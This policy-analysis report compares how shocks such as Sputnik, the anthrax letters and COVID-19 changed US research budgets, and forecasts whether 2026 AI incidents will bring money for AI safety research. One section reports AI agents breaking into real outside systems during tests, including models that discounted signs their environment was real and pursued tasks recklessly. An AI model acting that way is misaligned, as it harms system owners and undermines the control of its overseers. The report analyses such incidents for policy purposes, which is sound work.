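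NIAID did change some of its programmes. It prioritised research on "prototype" pathogens, representatives of each family of viruses known to infect people, so that work on one could speed up a vaccine for its relatives. It also set up a network of centres to study how viruses pass from wildlife to people. Both changes fitted within the existing category and budget.

### COVID-19: the plan that Congress did not fund

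Long-term funding was supposed to come from a separate effort to prepare for the next pandemic. President Biden's advisers asked for it several times.

| Date | Proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Summer 2021 | $30 billion in the Democrats' large spending bill |
| September 3, 2021 | A $65.3 billion plan over about ten years, beginning with $15 billion from the same bill |
| September 15, 2021 | A House committee votes for $16 billion |
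| Autumn 2021 | Senators discuss $8 billion at most |
| March 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years in the president's budget |

Congress funded neither the plan nor the later request. The spending bill stalled in the Senate in December 2021.

The White House science adviser, Eric Lander, and the National Security Council's director for biodefence, Beth Cameron, presented the proposal on a press call (*On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, 2021). Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal* reported that they wanted faster vaccine development, testing and production, run from a "mission control" modelled on the Apollo programme. Judged by its detail, the proposal was far readier than biodefence research had been in January 2002.

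At about $6.5 billion a year, the White House plan also looked cheap next to the damage from COVID-19. Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022) put the pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. If such a pandemic happens once a century, the average loss is $160 billion a year, and the think tank argued that spending up to that much on prevention would be worthwhile. The plan came to 4 percent of that ceiling. The ceiling is generous because it assumes that the money would prevent the whole loss, but the plan would have paid for itself by preventing a twentieth of it.

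The money for pandemic preparedness had to compete with childcare, climate, health insurance and much else that Democrats were trying to fit into a bill whose total kept shrinking. The journalist Eric Levitz, quoted by Common Dreams (2021), pointed out that people who will die in the next pandemic don't know who they are and can't call their representatives. Older Americans who wanted dental and hearing benefits from Medicare had AARP, a large lobby, to press for them. Public health groups supported preparedness, and 25 organisations signed a letter asking for $16 billion, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *25 Stakeholder Groups ask Congress to Support the $16 Billion Funding Level* (2021), but these were experts without many voters behind them. An opinion piece in The Hill cited polls showing that the public wanted the money, but polls don't show what people would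 give up for it.

### Why the deadliest shock left the smallest mark

| | Sputnik | Anthrax letters | COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American deaths | none | 5 | more than 600,000 by August 2021 |
| Budget line | NSF | NIAID biodefence | NIAID, regular budget |
| Level when it happened | $50 million (1958) | $42 million (2001) | $5,885 million (2020) |
| Two budgets later | $159 million | $1,162 million | $6,323 million |
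| Ratio | 3.2 | 28 | 1.07 |

Part of this contrast comes from the different starting shares. Biodefence was 2 percent of NIAID's budget before the anthrax letters, so it had room to grow enormously. By 2021 the wider category that includes emerging diseases already took 41 percent of the institute's outside research money. Doubling that share would have used four-fifths of that money and displaced most of the research on HIV, asthma and allergies. A smaller rise was possible, but that didn't happen either. NIAID's figures also leave out other parts of government, such as the health department's office for late-stage drug and vaccine development. But the agencies that handle health emergencies think they are short of money. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that they asked for $53.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to 2029, against the $20 billion they would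 get if funding stays flat.

The money for COVID-19 also went to a goal that the government could reach. Vaccines removed the most urgent reason for spending, and the White House presented its preparedness plan nine months after the first Americans had been vaccinated. The sponsors of the Sputnik and anthrax money could still point to a threat, because the Soviet Union was still there after the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958, and nobody could say when the threat of bioterrorism had ended.

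Biden's advisers presented pandemic preparedness as a security matter, but that did not get the money through Congress. They called a pandemic a biological threat and put a National Security Council official in front of the press. The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) asked for protection against "biological catastrophes" of every kind. This failure weakens the case that a human enemy makes the difference, although McClure's advice to call an education bill a defence bill and the speed of the biodefence money both support it.

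Competition for money better explains why the plan failed. Biodefence funding came in the last year of a promised doubling of the NIH budget, when there was enough money for other programmes too. The emergency money in 2020 did not have to come out of existing budgets. Only the preparedness plan had to compete with popular programmes for a share of a shrinking total, and it lost. One case of each kind is too few to prove that competition was decisive, and the plan's sponsors might have done better if they had asked a year earlier, while people were still afraid.

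COVID-19 may have weakened the biodefence research effort that followed the anthrax letters. In February 2026, Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reported that NIAID staff had orders to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website. In *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* (2026), the leaders of NIH and NIAID acknowledge a "breach of trust" and argue that the institute should supply evidence and stay out of setting policy. NIAID is now merging its three old areas into two, neither of which has biodefence in its name.

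NIAID's funding has not yet changed to match its stated plans. The president's request for 2027 would cut NIAID's budget by 27 percent, but NIAID's breakdown of the request by the old categories gives biodefence and emerging diseases 36.9 percent of outside research, the same share as in 2025. Budget staff evidently applied the old proportions to a smaller total. Congress gave NIAID $6.6 billion for 2026 after the president had asked for $4.2 billion, so the cut may not happen. If it doesn't, the 25-year-old category could disappear from NIAID's plans while most of its research continues under the heading of infectious disease.

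## What separates the cases that moved from those that did not

Six of the ten episodes in the table concern AI, and the other four are American responses to older shocks. The sponsor is whoever pushed the proposal from inside government. The months run from the trigger to the first money a government voted or assigned for the purpose.

| Episode | Trigger | Policy image | Ready proposal | Sponsor | Budget timing | Months to first money | Result |
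| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Soviet satellite | National defence | Education bills that had failed before | Senators Johnson and Hill | New money in the next budget | 9 | Reordering |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Five deaths, just after September 11 | Defence against terrorism | 95 existing grants, no full agenda | White House, Anthony Fauci | Last year of a promised doubling of the NIH budget | 12 at most | Reordering |
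| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Pandemic | Emergency | Earlier research on the spike protein | President Trump | Emergency money outside the yearly budget | About 4 | Temporary spending |
| Pandemic preparedness, 2021 | The same pandemic | Biological threat | Detailed $65 billion plan | White House science adviser | Competed with popular programmes in a shrinking bill | Never | Nothing |
| US research plans, 2016–2023 | Scheduled revisions | American leadership | The previous list | Committee of agencies | No money attached | None | New wording only |
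| China, 2017 | AlphaGo, then American AI reports | Falling behind | The engineering academy's AI 2.0 | Science ministry | Added between five-year plans | 11 to join the list of megaprojects | Layering; AI later ranked first among frontier fields |
| UK safety institute, 2023 | ChatGPT, then public warnings | Economic chance, then danger | The vaccine taskforce as a model | Rishi Sunak | New money, no cuts elsewhere | 5 | Reordering through layering |
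| US safety institute, 2023 | ChatGPT | Protecting the public | Calls for better testing | President Biden | Small item in a yearly spending law | About 15 | Layering |
| US change of president, 2025 | Election | Race for dominance | Twelve suggested research areas | President Trump, Michael Kratsios | Proposed cuts that Congress mostly rejected | None | New wording only |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | No clear event | Rivalry and faster science | Existing supercomputers and data | President Trump | $150 million voted four months before the launch | Money came first | Too early to tell |

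### Capability, alarm and politics

The size of a capability jump does not by itself explain whether governments changed their priorities. GPT-3 raised METR's time horizon more than fourfold over GPT-2, yet the next American budget request for AI research rose by an unremarkable 9 percent. ChatGPT brought another fourfold gain and GPT-4 a nearly sevenfold one, but British ministers announced their taskforce the day before GPT-4 came out, in response to the widely discussed ChatGPT.

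AI capability limits what a government can do, since a safety institute needs models worth testing. But capabilities advanced every year, including years when governments committed no new money.

Focusing events are a better explanation. Sputnik, the anthrax letters and the pandemic each brought large sums within a year. But the preparedness plan got nothing, even though it was detailed and responded to the deadliest event in the table. The vaccine money may have been the response, and the alarm may have faded by the autumn of 2021, but in that case the event alone doesn't explain how long the money lasts.

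AlphaGo and ChatGPT harmed nobody when they appeared, so they don't fit the usual definition of a focusing event. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion of ChatGPT, recommends widening the definition to include product launches, public prototypes and chief executives' presentations, because people use these occasions to argue about the future and find allies. The wider definition fits China and Britain much better. But it makes a popular product launch both a capability jump and a focusing event, so the ChatGPT case can't separate the two explanations. GPT-3 is a better test because it was a large advance that few people outside the field noticed, and on that evidence attention matters more than capability.

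The remaining possible explanation is politics, either a change of government or rivalry with other countries. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the American research plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration". That is true of the plan's tone and of some new paragraphs, but the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both kept every heading they inherited.

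The change of president in 2025 did more, altering the official vocabulary within months. The White House also asked for deep cuts to science, but Congress kept most of the money where it was. Zhang (2026), in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, reported that NIST, the parent of the AI testing center, and the Energy Department's science office received slight increases.

There is some weaker evidence that elections disrupt AI policy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The facilitators recalled that American elections tended to disrupt long-term strategy, that China was usually more consistent, and that government policy was slow and mostly reactive. A game can replay the same history many times,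 which helps when there are so few real cases. But these are three facilitators' impressions of players' behaviour, and the players' assumptions about governments presumably shaped what they did.

Rivalry is present in most of the episodes where money moved, but it is also a constant theme in Washington, so it can't explain why money moves in one year and not the next. In the 2025 priorities memo, quoted by Axios, Vought and Kratsios warned that "our adversaries pursue whole-of-nation approaches" to technology. The White House security strategy of August 2026 lists adversaries' investment, theft of technology and control of minerals among the main trends facing the country. Rivalry better explains where the money goes, since officials who think about a race fund things that help to win it.

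Britain in 2023 fits neither version of the political explanation. The same party had been in power for more than a decade. Ministers talked about "sovereign" capability in the spring, but by November they had a body that tested models for danger, and competition with another country is a poor reason to set one up.

Budget timing best separates the cases. The sponsors of the Sputnik, anthrax, vaccine and British funding could spend without taking money from anyone else, but those of the preparedness plan could not. Control over the money also matters. The British and American safety institutes had the same trigger, but Sunak could commit money in five months while Biden had to wait about fifteen for Congress.

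This pattern deserves some suspicion because the explanation was chosen after looking at the table. A yes-or-no column filled in by coin toss would match the outcomes in at least eight of the ten episodes about 5 percent of the time. The table has five columns that could serve as explanations, so the chance that at least one would fit that well by luck is about one in four. The real chance is probably higher, since deciding what counts as "new money" or a "ready proposal" takes judgement.

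### The events that go uncounted

A larger problem is how the episodes in the table were chosen. Sputnik and the anthrax letters are famous in science policy partly because money followed them. Alarms that didn't change budgets rarely get written about, so they rarely come to mind as comparisons. A list of famous shocks will therefore make shocks look more powerful than they are.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined whether countries that suffered worse disasters between 2007 and 2011 then did more to reduce the risk, and found no association across 85 countries. It measured risk reduction by governments' own ratings, from 1 to 5, of their progress on 22 activities such as early warning and public education. It compared each country's disasters with that country's average over earlier decades, so that the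 standard for a bad year could differ between Canada and Bangladesh.

The study found almost no relationship between disaster deaths and policy improvement, and the slight one it found was negative. About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement, whether or not their disaster deaths had been unusually high. Someone could easily find many countries where better policy followed a terrible flood, but those cases alone wouldn't show whether floods cause reform. Chile and Japan both had about two and a half to three times their usual disaster deaths, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points and Japan's hardly changed.

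The lesson about sampling holds despite the study's weaknesses. Governments may overrate themselves, and four years may be too short for a reform to show. Japan also had less room to improve than most countries, although adjusting for starting scores gave the same result. Disaster policy may also differ from AI policy. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an article on focusing events, cautions that such events work differently at different times and in different fields.

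A better method is to settle the list of events before looking at the responses. Birkland's *After Disaster* came close by studying four whole classes of disaster, including the ones that changed little.

For AI, a fair sample could include every fourfold rise in METR's time horizon. There are about eight between GPT-2's two seconds and a working week in November 2026, and most made no headlines. The sample would also include every change of governing party over the same period and every AI accident that passed a fixed level of press coverage, even if the public forgot it in a week. Researchers would then record what happened to wording, funding and programmes in each country over the next two budgets.

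They would also need to look at periods when none of these things happened, because a small goal's share of funding sometimes doubles for no obvious reason. Without that base rate, a doubling after an accident means little. Eight steps in three countries would give 24 observations, but more than half of the steps came after GPT-4, so their two-budget windows overlap and fewer than 24 of the observations are independent.

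Part of this work has already been done for China, for the wording of policy. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) trains a classifier to compare pairs of policy directives and label how policy changed between them. The paper applies it to China's AI directives from 1980 to 2024, at several levels of government, and includes pairs in which nothing changed. Only 9.7 percent of national pairs and 1.6 percent of provincial pairs showed a change of direction. The provinces mostly continued or implemented existing policy, though Anhui changed direction about thirty times as often as Jilin.

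When Chinese policy did change, it mostly grew. The researchers counted 1,147 expansions and 86 restrictions in the Xi era, about thirteen to one, along with 18 outright reversals. The American plan similarly gained two strategies and lost none, so adding seems easier than cutting in both systems. The study measures text, not money, and the researchers made few spot checks (on a later set of documents, eight of ten labels were right), but unlike a table of famous episodes, it counts the times when nothing happened.

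### Whether stability is a mistake

There is a decent argument that a research plan should stay the same when frontier capabilities jump, though an unchanged plan has so far looked like a failure to respond.

In the 2023 plan, the National Science and Technology Council wanted federal money to go to problems that other sectors neglect. Companies already pay for frontier research, so that goal doesn't change each time one of them releases a better model. Broad headings also let agencies take up new topics without rewriting the plan, as when the 2023 plan included GPT-4 under its first strategy.

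Research also takes time. Kratsios and Vought asked agencies in July 2026 for more grants of five years or longer, because the most important results of an ambitious project may take years to appear. A plan that followed every forecast would make such grants impossible. Between two expert surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and by early 2026 some well-known forecasters had moved their own dates later again.

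Those figures come from Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it.) They advise tying different policies to different signals. Security measures should respond to a model's demonstrated capabilities before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs, though governments have to build the systems to deliver it earlier. Support for research should continue whatever anyone believes about timing, because programmes and people take years to develop and interrupting support wastes both.

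The anthrax money partly bears them out, since the number of NIAID's other grants fell once the institute's budget stopped growing quickly.

Long grants make priorities hard to change. Suppose every grant lasts five years, an agency pays for them year by year, and its budget is flat. Only a fifth of the money becomes available for new grants each year. To raise a goal from 2 to 4 percent of spending within two budgets, officials would have to give it 7 percent of new awards in both years, three and a half times its old share. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to set aside the full cost of a long grant in its first year. Switching would mean fewer new grants for a while, but afterward 4 percent of new awards would be enough.

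The most obvious complaint about the American list is that it can't direct research. If nothing is ever removed or ranked above anything else, an agency official can justify nearly any project by citing it. ITIF wanted the next plan to have one guiding goal, "unlocking AI", and to prioritize research that connects how a system is designed to how well it performs. Safety researchers might not like the result, since such a plan could direct research away from their field, but they would at least know how their work ranked and could contest the ranking.

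NITRD says the next plan will cover federal research for three to five years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can finish would double ten times in three years, a thousandfold rise. Nobody knows whether that pace will last, but even if only half of those doublings happen, the drafters will be choosing priorities for systems very unlike the ones they know.

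Stable plans also preserve whatever funding shares a government happened to start with. Safety research gets somewhere between half a percent and a few percent of American public AI research money, and nobody in government has published a reason for that level. A small public share could still be a considered choice, because companies fund a good deal of safety work, though they have less reason to fund it than to build models. But the plans contain no argument for keeping the share small.

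A government that catches up all at once has already been behind for years, and it tends to spend money less well when it hurries. Officials settled on sums for biodefence and for the British taskforce before they had detailed plans for using them. A field can't double its number of experienced researchers in one budget year, so part of a sudden funding increase goes to people who are still learning the subject.

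## When safety concerns could reorder AI research funding

Safety concerns may soon give American officials a reason to change AI research funding faster. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems, and by September the dangers of advanced AI were a prominent public issue. The White House and Congress have responded mostly with security measures, tests and promises of audits, and have provided almost no money for research.

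### The incidents of 2026

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*

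Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models tried to conceal what they did in those four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

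In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

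These events only loosely fit the definition of a focusing event. They did little visible harm and weren't rare, and companies disclosed most of them one at a time, weeks or months after they happened. Officials knew about the cryptography case before the public did. Coxon's resignation harmed nobody, but it probably did the most to turn scattered technical reports into a single story.

Officials can also disagree about whether the break-ins show a security problem (an intruder in a government portal), a testing problem (a badly configured experiment) or a control problem (a model that continues despite signs that it is doing damage). Only a control problem clearly calls for AI safety research, because a security team can patch a portal and an engineer can disconnect a test from the internet.

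### What officials did

| Response | Date in 2026 | What it involves | Money for research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate bill S. 3952 | February 26 | Gives the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, a basis in law | A section on "grand challenges"; a separate law would have to provide the money |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2 | Cyber defence, classified tests of models' hacking ability, voluntary early access for the government | A search for existing grant funds |
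| House bill on CAISI | June 25, in committee | Gives CAISI a basis in law under a new name | Authorises $20 million a year for the centre |
| White House Accord | September 29 | Six companies promise internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | December 3 | Sets dates for the accord's promises | None |

The first three came before Anthropic's disclosures, so they can't be responses to them. But they show what officials already had in mind when the disclosures caused alarm.

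President Trump's June order is the most detailed. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Under the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Trump ruled out any mandatory licence.

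One clause of the order, on grants, gave the budget office 30 days to find out whether any existing programme had spare money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection", a field closer to cybersecurity than to AI safety research. The order as a whole still responded quickly to what models can do, and officials treated those capabilities as a matter for security agencies.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the September accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Their promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

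The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to check compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

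Two Republican and two Democratic U.S. senators introduced S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would give CAISI 17 functions, including red-teaming, measuring reliability, detecting synthetic images and listing occupations that need training. None of them concerns interpretability or keeping control of a system that acts against its users' wishes. The bill's title on research has one section on public data and one on grand challenges.

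The House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to provide the money in another law. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet say what the centre needs. In fiscal 2026 Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, CAISI's parent, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The bill's $20 million would double that maximum but equal only about half a percent of federal AI research spending.

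Attention has gone to testing, security and audits because they are easier to start than research programmes. Companies pay for audits, so Congress doesn't have to appropriate money and no agency loses any. The White House can also announce a deadline within weeks. A research programme has to get through the budget office and Congress, and its results arrive years later, so officials under pressure to be seen doing something will usually choose the audit.

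Audits could eventually create demand for research, though. Kratsios has called measuring AI models an open scientific question, and the companies have until December 31 to hire auditors who will have to measure them anyway. If an auditor reports that nobody knows how to vouch for a model, officials will have a reason to pay for better methods. But the accord also leaves room for an auditor to check only whether a company followed its own procedures, which would produce no such report.

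### Do lawmakers follow the public?

The September surge matters for budgets only if public attention reaches lawmakers. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the best direct test of this for AI. Schiff collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to mark whether each item discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, and an item could count in more than one category.

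Schiff then compared the three groups week by week. Two series that both rise over three years will look related even if neither affects the other, so he used ARIMA models, which account for the trend in a series and its dependence on its own recent past. This let him test whether Congress tweeted unusually often in the same weeks as the public. The table shows how many more tweets members of Congress sent in a week when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher.

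| Subject | Extra tweets from Congress | Rise over a usual week | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All AI | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a busy week in Congress was associated with only 2.4 percent more public tweeting. Schiff also ran a vector autoregression, which predicts each group's attention from all three groups' attention over the previous two weeks. Public attention accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no such effect on the public. He concluded that the public leads lawmakers on AI, but only when it discusses AI in general or AI's economic side.

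The finding about the public's lead is fairly solid, but the one about ethics is weaker than it sounds. Its p-value of 0.149 implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −5 to +31 percent for the ethics effect, so the data are compatible with no influence and with as much influence as the 20 percent Schiff found for innovation. There were too few tweets from Congress, about seven in a usual week, to distinguish between these possibilities.

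Another of Schiff's results may matter more for 2026. Ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half in three years, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Lawmakers' interest in ethics came from something other than public pressure on Twitter, perhaps the press, experts or their own staff.

The study has limits as a guide to the present. It ends three years before ChatGPT, it has no separate category for safety, and people who tweet with #AI are probably keener on the technology than most voters. Schiff's models also leave out elections and focusing events, and the autumn of 2026 had both. Members of Congress can also tweet about AI without having to find money for it, as they must for an appropriation.

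Opinion research doesn't suggest that voters are asking for safety research either. Schiff cites a 2023 study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues that found more public support for adopting AI than for regulating it, although the public was more sceptical of its use than experts were. More recently, CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states in November 2026. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained about utility bills, water and air pollution.

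The congressional elections, in which Democrats won both houses, followed a similar pattern. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few races but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House in January, said his first call with Trump since the election had focused on healthcare and immigration (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

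Interpretability research does not lower electricity bills, so the new Congress could easily be the most active yet on AI, holding hearings and passing new laws, without changing research funding.

### Whether a warning shot is enough

People who worry about advanced AI sometimes hope for a "warning shot", an incident frightening enough to make governments act but too small to be a catastrophe. A common reply is that a warning shot only opens a policy window, and that someone must already have prepared proposals and found allies. ChatGPT is often cited as an example because it set off a rush of policy-making, little of which lasted.

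The older cases mostly support that reply. Lister Hill had an education bill ready when Sputnik was launched, and seismologists had proposals ready for each earthquake. But preparation was not enough for the 2021 pandemic plan, and it is not always necessary, since biodefence had a budget figure before it had a research agenda. A sponsor who controls the budget seems to matter more than a finished plan.

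AI safety research currently has half of what Hill had. Bipartisan bills exist, but they are about a testing centre, and the House sponsor says he can't estimate its cost. Nobody who controls a large budget has asked for a research programme. Safety researchers could make one much more likely by writing a proposal with costs, staff numbers and a list of agencies that could run it.

It is too early to conclude that the incidents disclosed in 2026 have failed to change research funding. The National Science Foundation's larger budget took effect nine months after Sputnik, and the funding that followed the anthrax attacks took up to a year. Counted from Anthropic's first disclosure, on July 30, 2026, those intervals end in April and July 2027. The effect of a long series of small incidents is harder to predict. Nineteen minor cases from one company could add up, like the sand in Baumgartner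 and Jones's comparison, or they could lead people to see such incidents as normal and harmless. The history of nuclear power supports the first possibility, since a decade of licensing disputes had turned opinion against it before the Three Mile Island accident, but that is a single case.

### The calendar

| Date | What is due |
| --- | --- |
| December 11, 2026 | The current stopgap spending law expires |
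| January 3, 2027 | The new Congress takes office |
| February 1, 2027 | Legal deadline for the president's fiscal 2028 request, which is often late |
| February or March 2027 | Likely end of the next stopgap |
| Summer 2027 | Congress drafts the fiscal 2028 spending bills; the White House issues its research memo for fiscal 2029 |
| October 1, 2027 | Fiscal 2028 begins |
| October 1, 2028 | Fiscal 2029 begins |
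| No date set | The national AI research plan, overdue since May 2026 |

It is almost too late for safety concerns to change fiscal 2027 funding. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reported that the House approved the current stopgap on September 1, earlier than usual. By then or soon after, House committees had finished all 12 regular spending bills, which cut nondefence spending and raise defence spending, according to the American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*. The Senate did not publish its science drafts until November 12. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, found that the drafts modestly increased funding for the National Science Foundation, whereas the House had backed a 20 percent cut.

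Neither chamber has finished its work, so another stopgap is likely. Senator Mike Rounds expects one that lasts until February or March, and the White House has reportedly suggested March 31 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House also wants the stopgap to include extra money for defence, the Golden Dome missile shield and fighting wildfires. A new safety research programme would have to wait for a full-year law.

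Congress could use the yearly defence policy bill as a shortcut to put CAISI, the testing centre, into law this winter or next, without giving it any more money. The bill nearly always becomes law and often carries unrelated measures, and Senate leaders plan to combine it with the stopgap.

Fiscal 2028 is the first budget in which the government could respond to the incidents, but the president's request is already mostly written. Agencies drafted their proposals in the autumn of 2026 under the July memo, which left out AI safety research. Any large sum for safety research in 2028 would probably have to come from Congress, in the bills it drafts next summer. If the White House follows the ordinary route of changing its memo and having agencies follow, the new spending would start in fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028, more than two years after the first break-ins.

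Congress could also change the plan itself. Members began preparing to renew the National AI Initiative Act, the law behind the research plan, at a January 2026 hearing described in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). A renewed act could require the White House to rank the plan's goals, which no edition has done.

### The odds

Federal budget tables have no line for AI safety research, so a reordering has to be measured by a proxy. On the narrowest count, where CAISI is nearly the whole field, a rise from $10 million to $20 million would double safety's share of AI research funding but change very little. A better test is whether yearly federal funding for AI safety research rises by at least $100 million between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2028. With total AI research funding at about $4.2 billion, that increase would double safety's share if the share is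 now below about 2.3 percent, which falls within the plausible range. Research counts if it studies how AI systems themselves behave, but not if it uses AI to find flaws in other software.

Three things have to happen for incidents to produce that money, and each estimate below assumes that the one before it has come true.

Attention to AI safety has a 65 percent chance of lasting until Congress settles the fiscal 2028 budget. A fair sign would be at least six congressional hearings mainly about AI safety or AI incidents in the second half of 2027. Concern about pandemics lost its force in Congress within two years of COVID-19's arrival, even though the disease killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. But AI companies will probably keep disclosing incidents, models are improving quickly, and the new Democratic committee chairs, unlike their predecessors, have a reason to hold hearings.

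There is an estimated 70 percent chance that an alarm about AI would lead to at least $100 million a year in new money for any kind of response to its dangers. Four of the six alarms that had American or British money at stake produced a sum of that order: Sputnik, the anthrax letters, the COVID-19 vaccines and the British taskforce. The pandemic preparedness plan got nothing, and the US safety institute got a tenth of that amount. Famous cases exaggerate the odds, as the study of disasters in 85 countries showed. But $100 million is small next to a defence budget that both parties expect to grow, which makes new money more likely.

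There is a 25 percent chance that at least $100 million of any new American research money goes to safety research. The closest precedent is the British package of October 2026, in which about a fifth of roughly £600 million clearly went to studying whether AI systems are safe. When the budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases jumped in 2003, after the anthrax attacks, 18 percent of the increase went to ordinary project grants. None of the American responses to AI so far has included new research money, and the only clause about grants is for work on detecting vulnerabilities.

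Multiplying these gives 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.25, or about 11 percent. This method tends to overlook other routes to the same result. A committee could fund the work even if attention fades, or the Pentagon's research agency could quietly deliver the programme on interpretability and control that the White House promised in 2025. If the 35 percent of cases where attention fades have a 30 percent chance of money and a 15 percent chance that it goes to research, they add about 2 points, for a total of 13 percent.

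The result depends a good deal on the three probabilities. Multiplying 50, 50 and 10 percent gives 2.5 percent, while multiplying 80, 85 and 40 percent gives 27 percent. Both sets are defensible, and the third factor accounts for most of the difference.

| Resolves by | Forecast | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 30, 2027 | Congress passes a full-year fiscal 2027 law for the science agencies, other than a year-long stopgap | 55% |
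| September 30, 2027 | CAISI gets at least $20 million for fiscal 2027 | 35% |
| December 31, 2027 | Congress gives CAISI a basis in law | 50% |
| December 31, 2027 | The White House publishes a new national AI research plan | 60% |
| December 31, 2027 | It publishes one that ranks safety first | 2% |
| December 31, 2027 | The fiscal 2029 memo names interpretability, control or robustness as a priority | 55% |
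| September 30, 2028 | At least $100 million a year in new federal money for defence against AI-enabled attacks | 50% |
| September 30, 2028 | At least $100 million a year in new federal money for AI safety research | 13% |

The memo is fairly likely to include these topics because the same two officials included them in 2025 and could easily add a line. The plan is the least likely to rank safety first because it doesn't rank its goals.

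The chances are better over a longer period. If nothing happens in fiscal 2028, a reasonable guess is 10 percent for the 2029 budget and 12 percent for each of the next two, which a president elected in November 2028 will largely shape. Including fiscal 2028, the total chance is about 39 percent by September 30, 2031, though it isn't likely in any single year. Capabilities will have changed so much by then that this estimate is accurate only to about the nearest ten percentage points.

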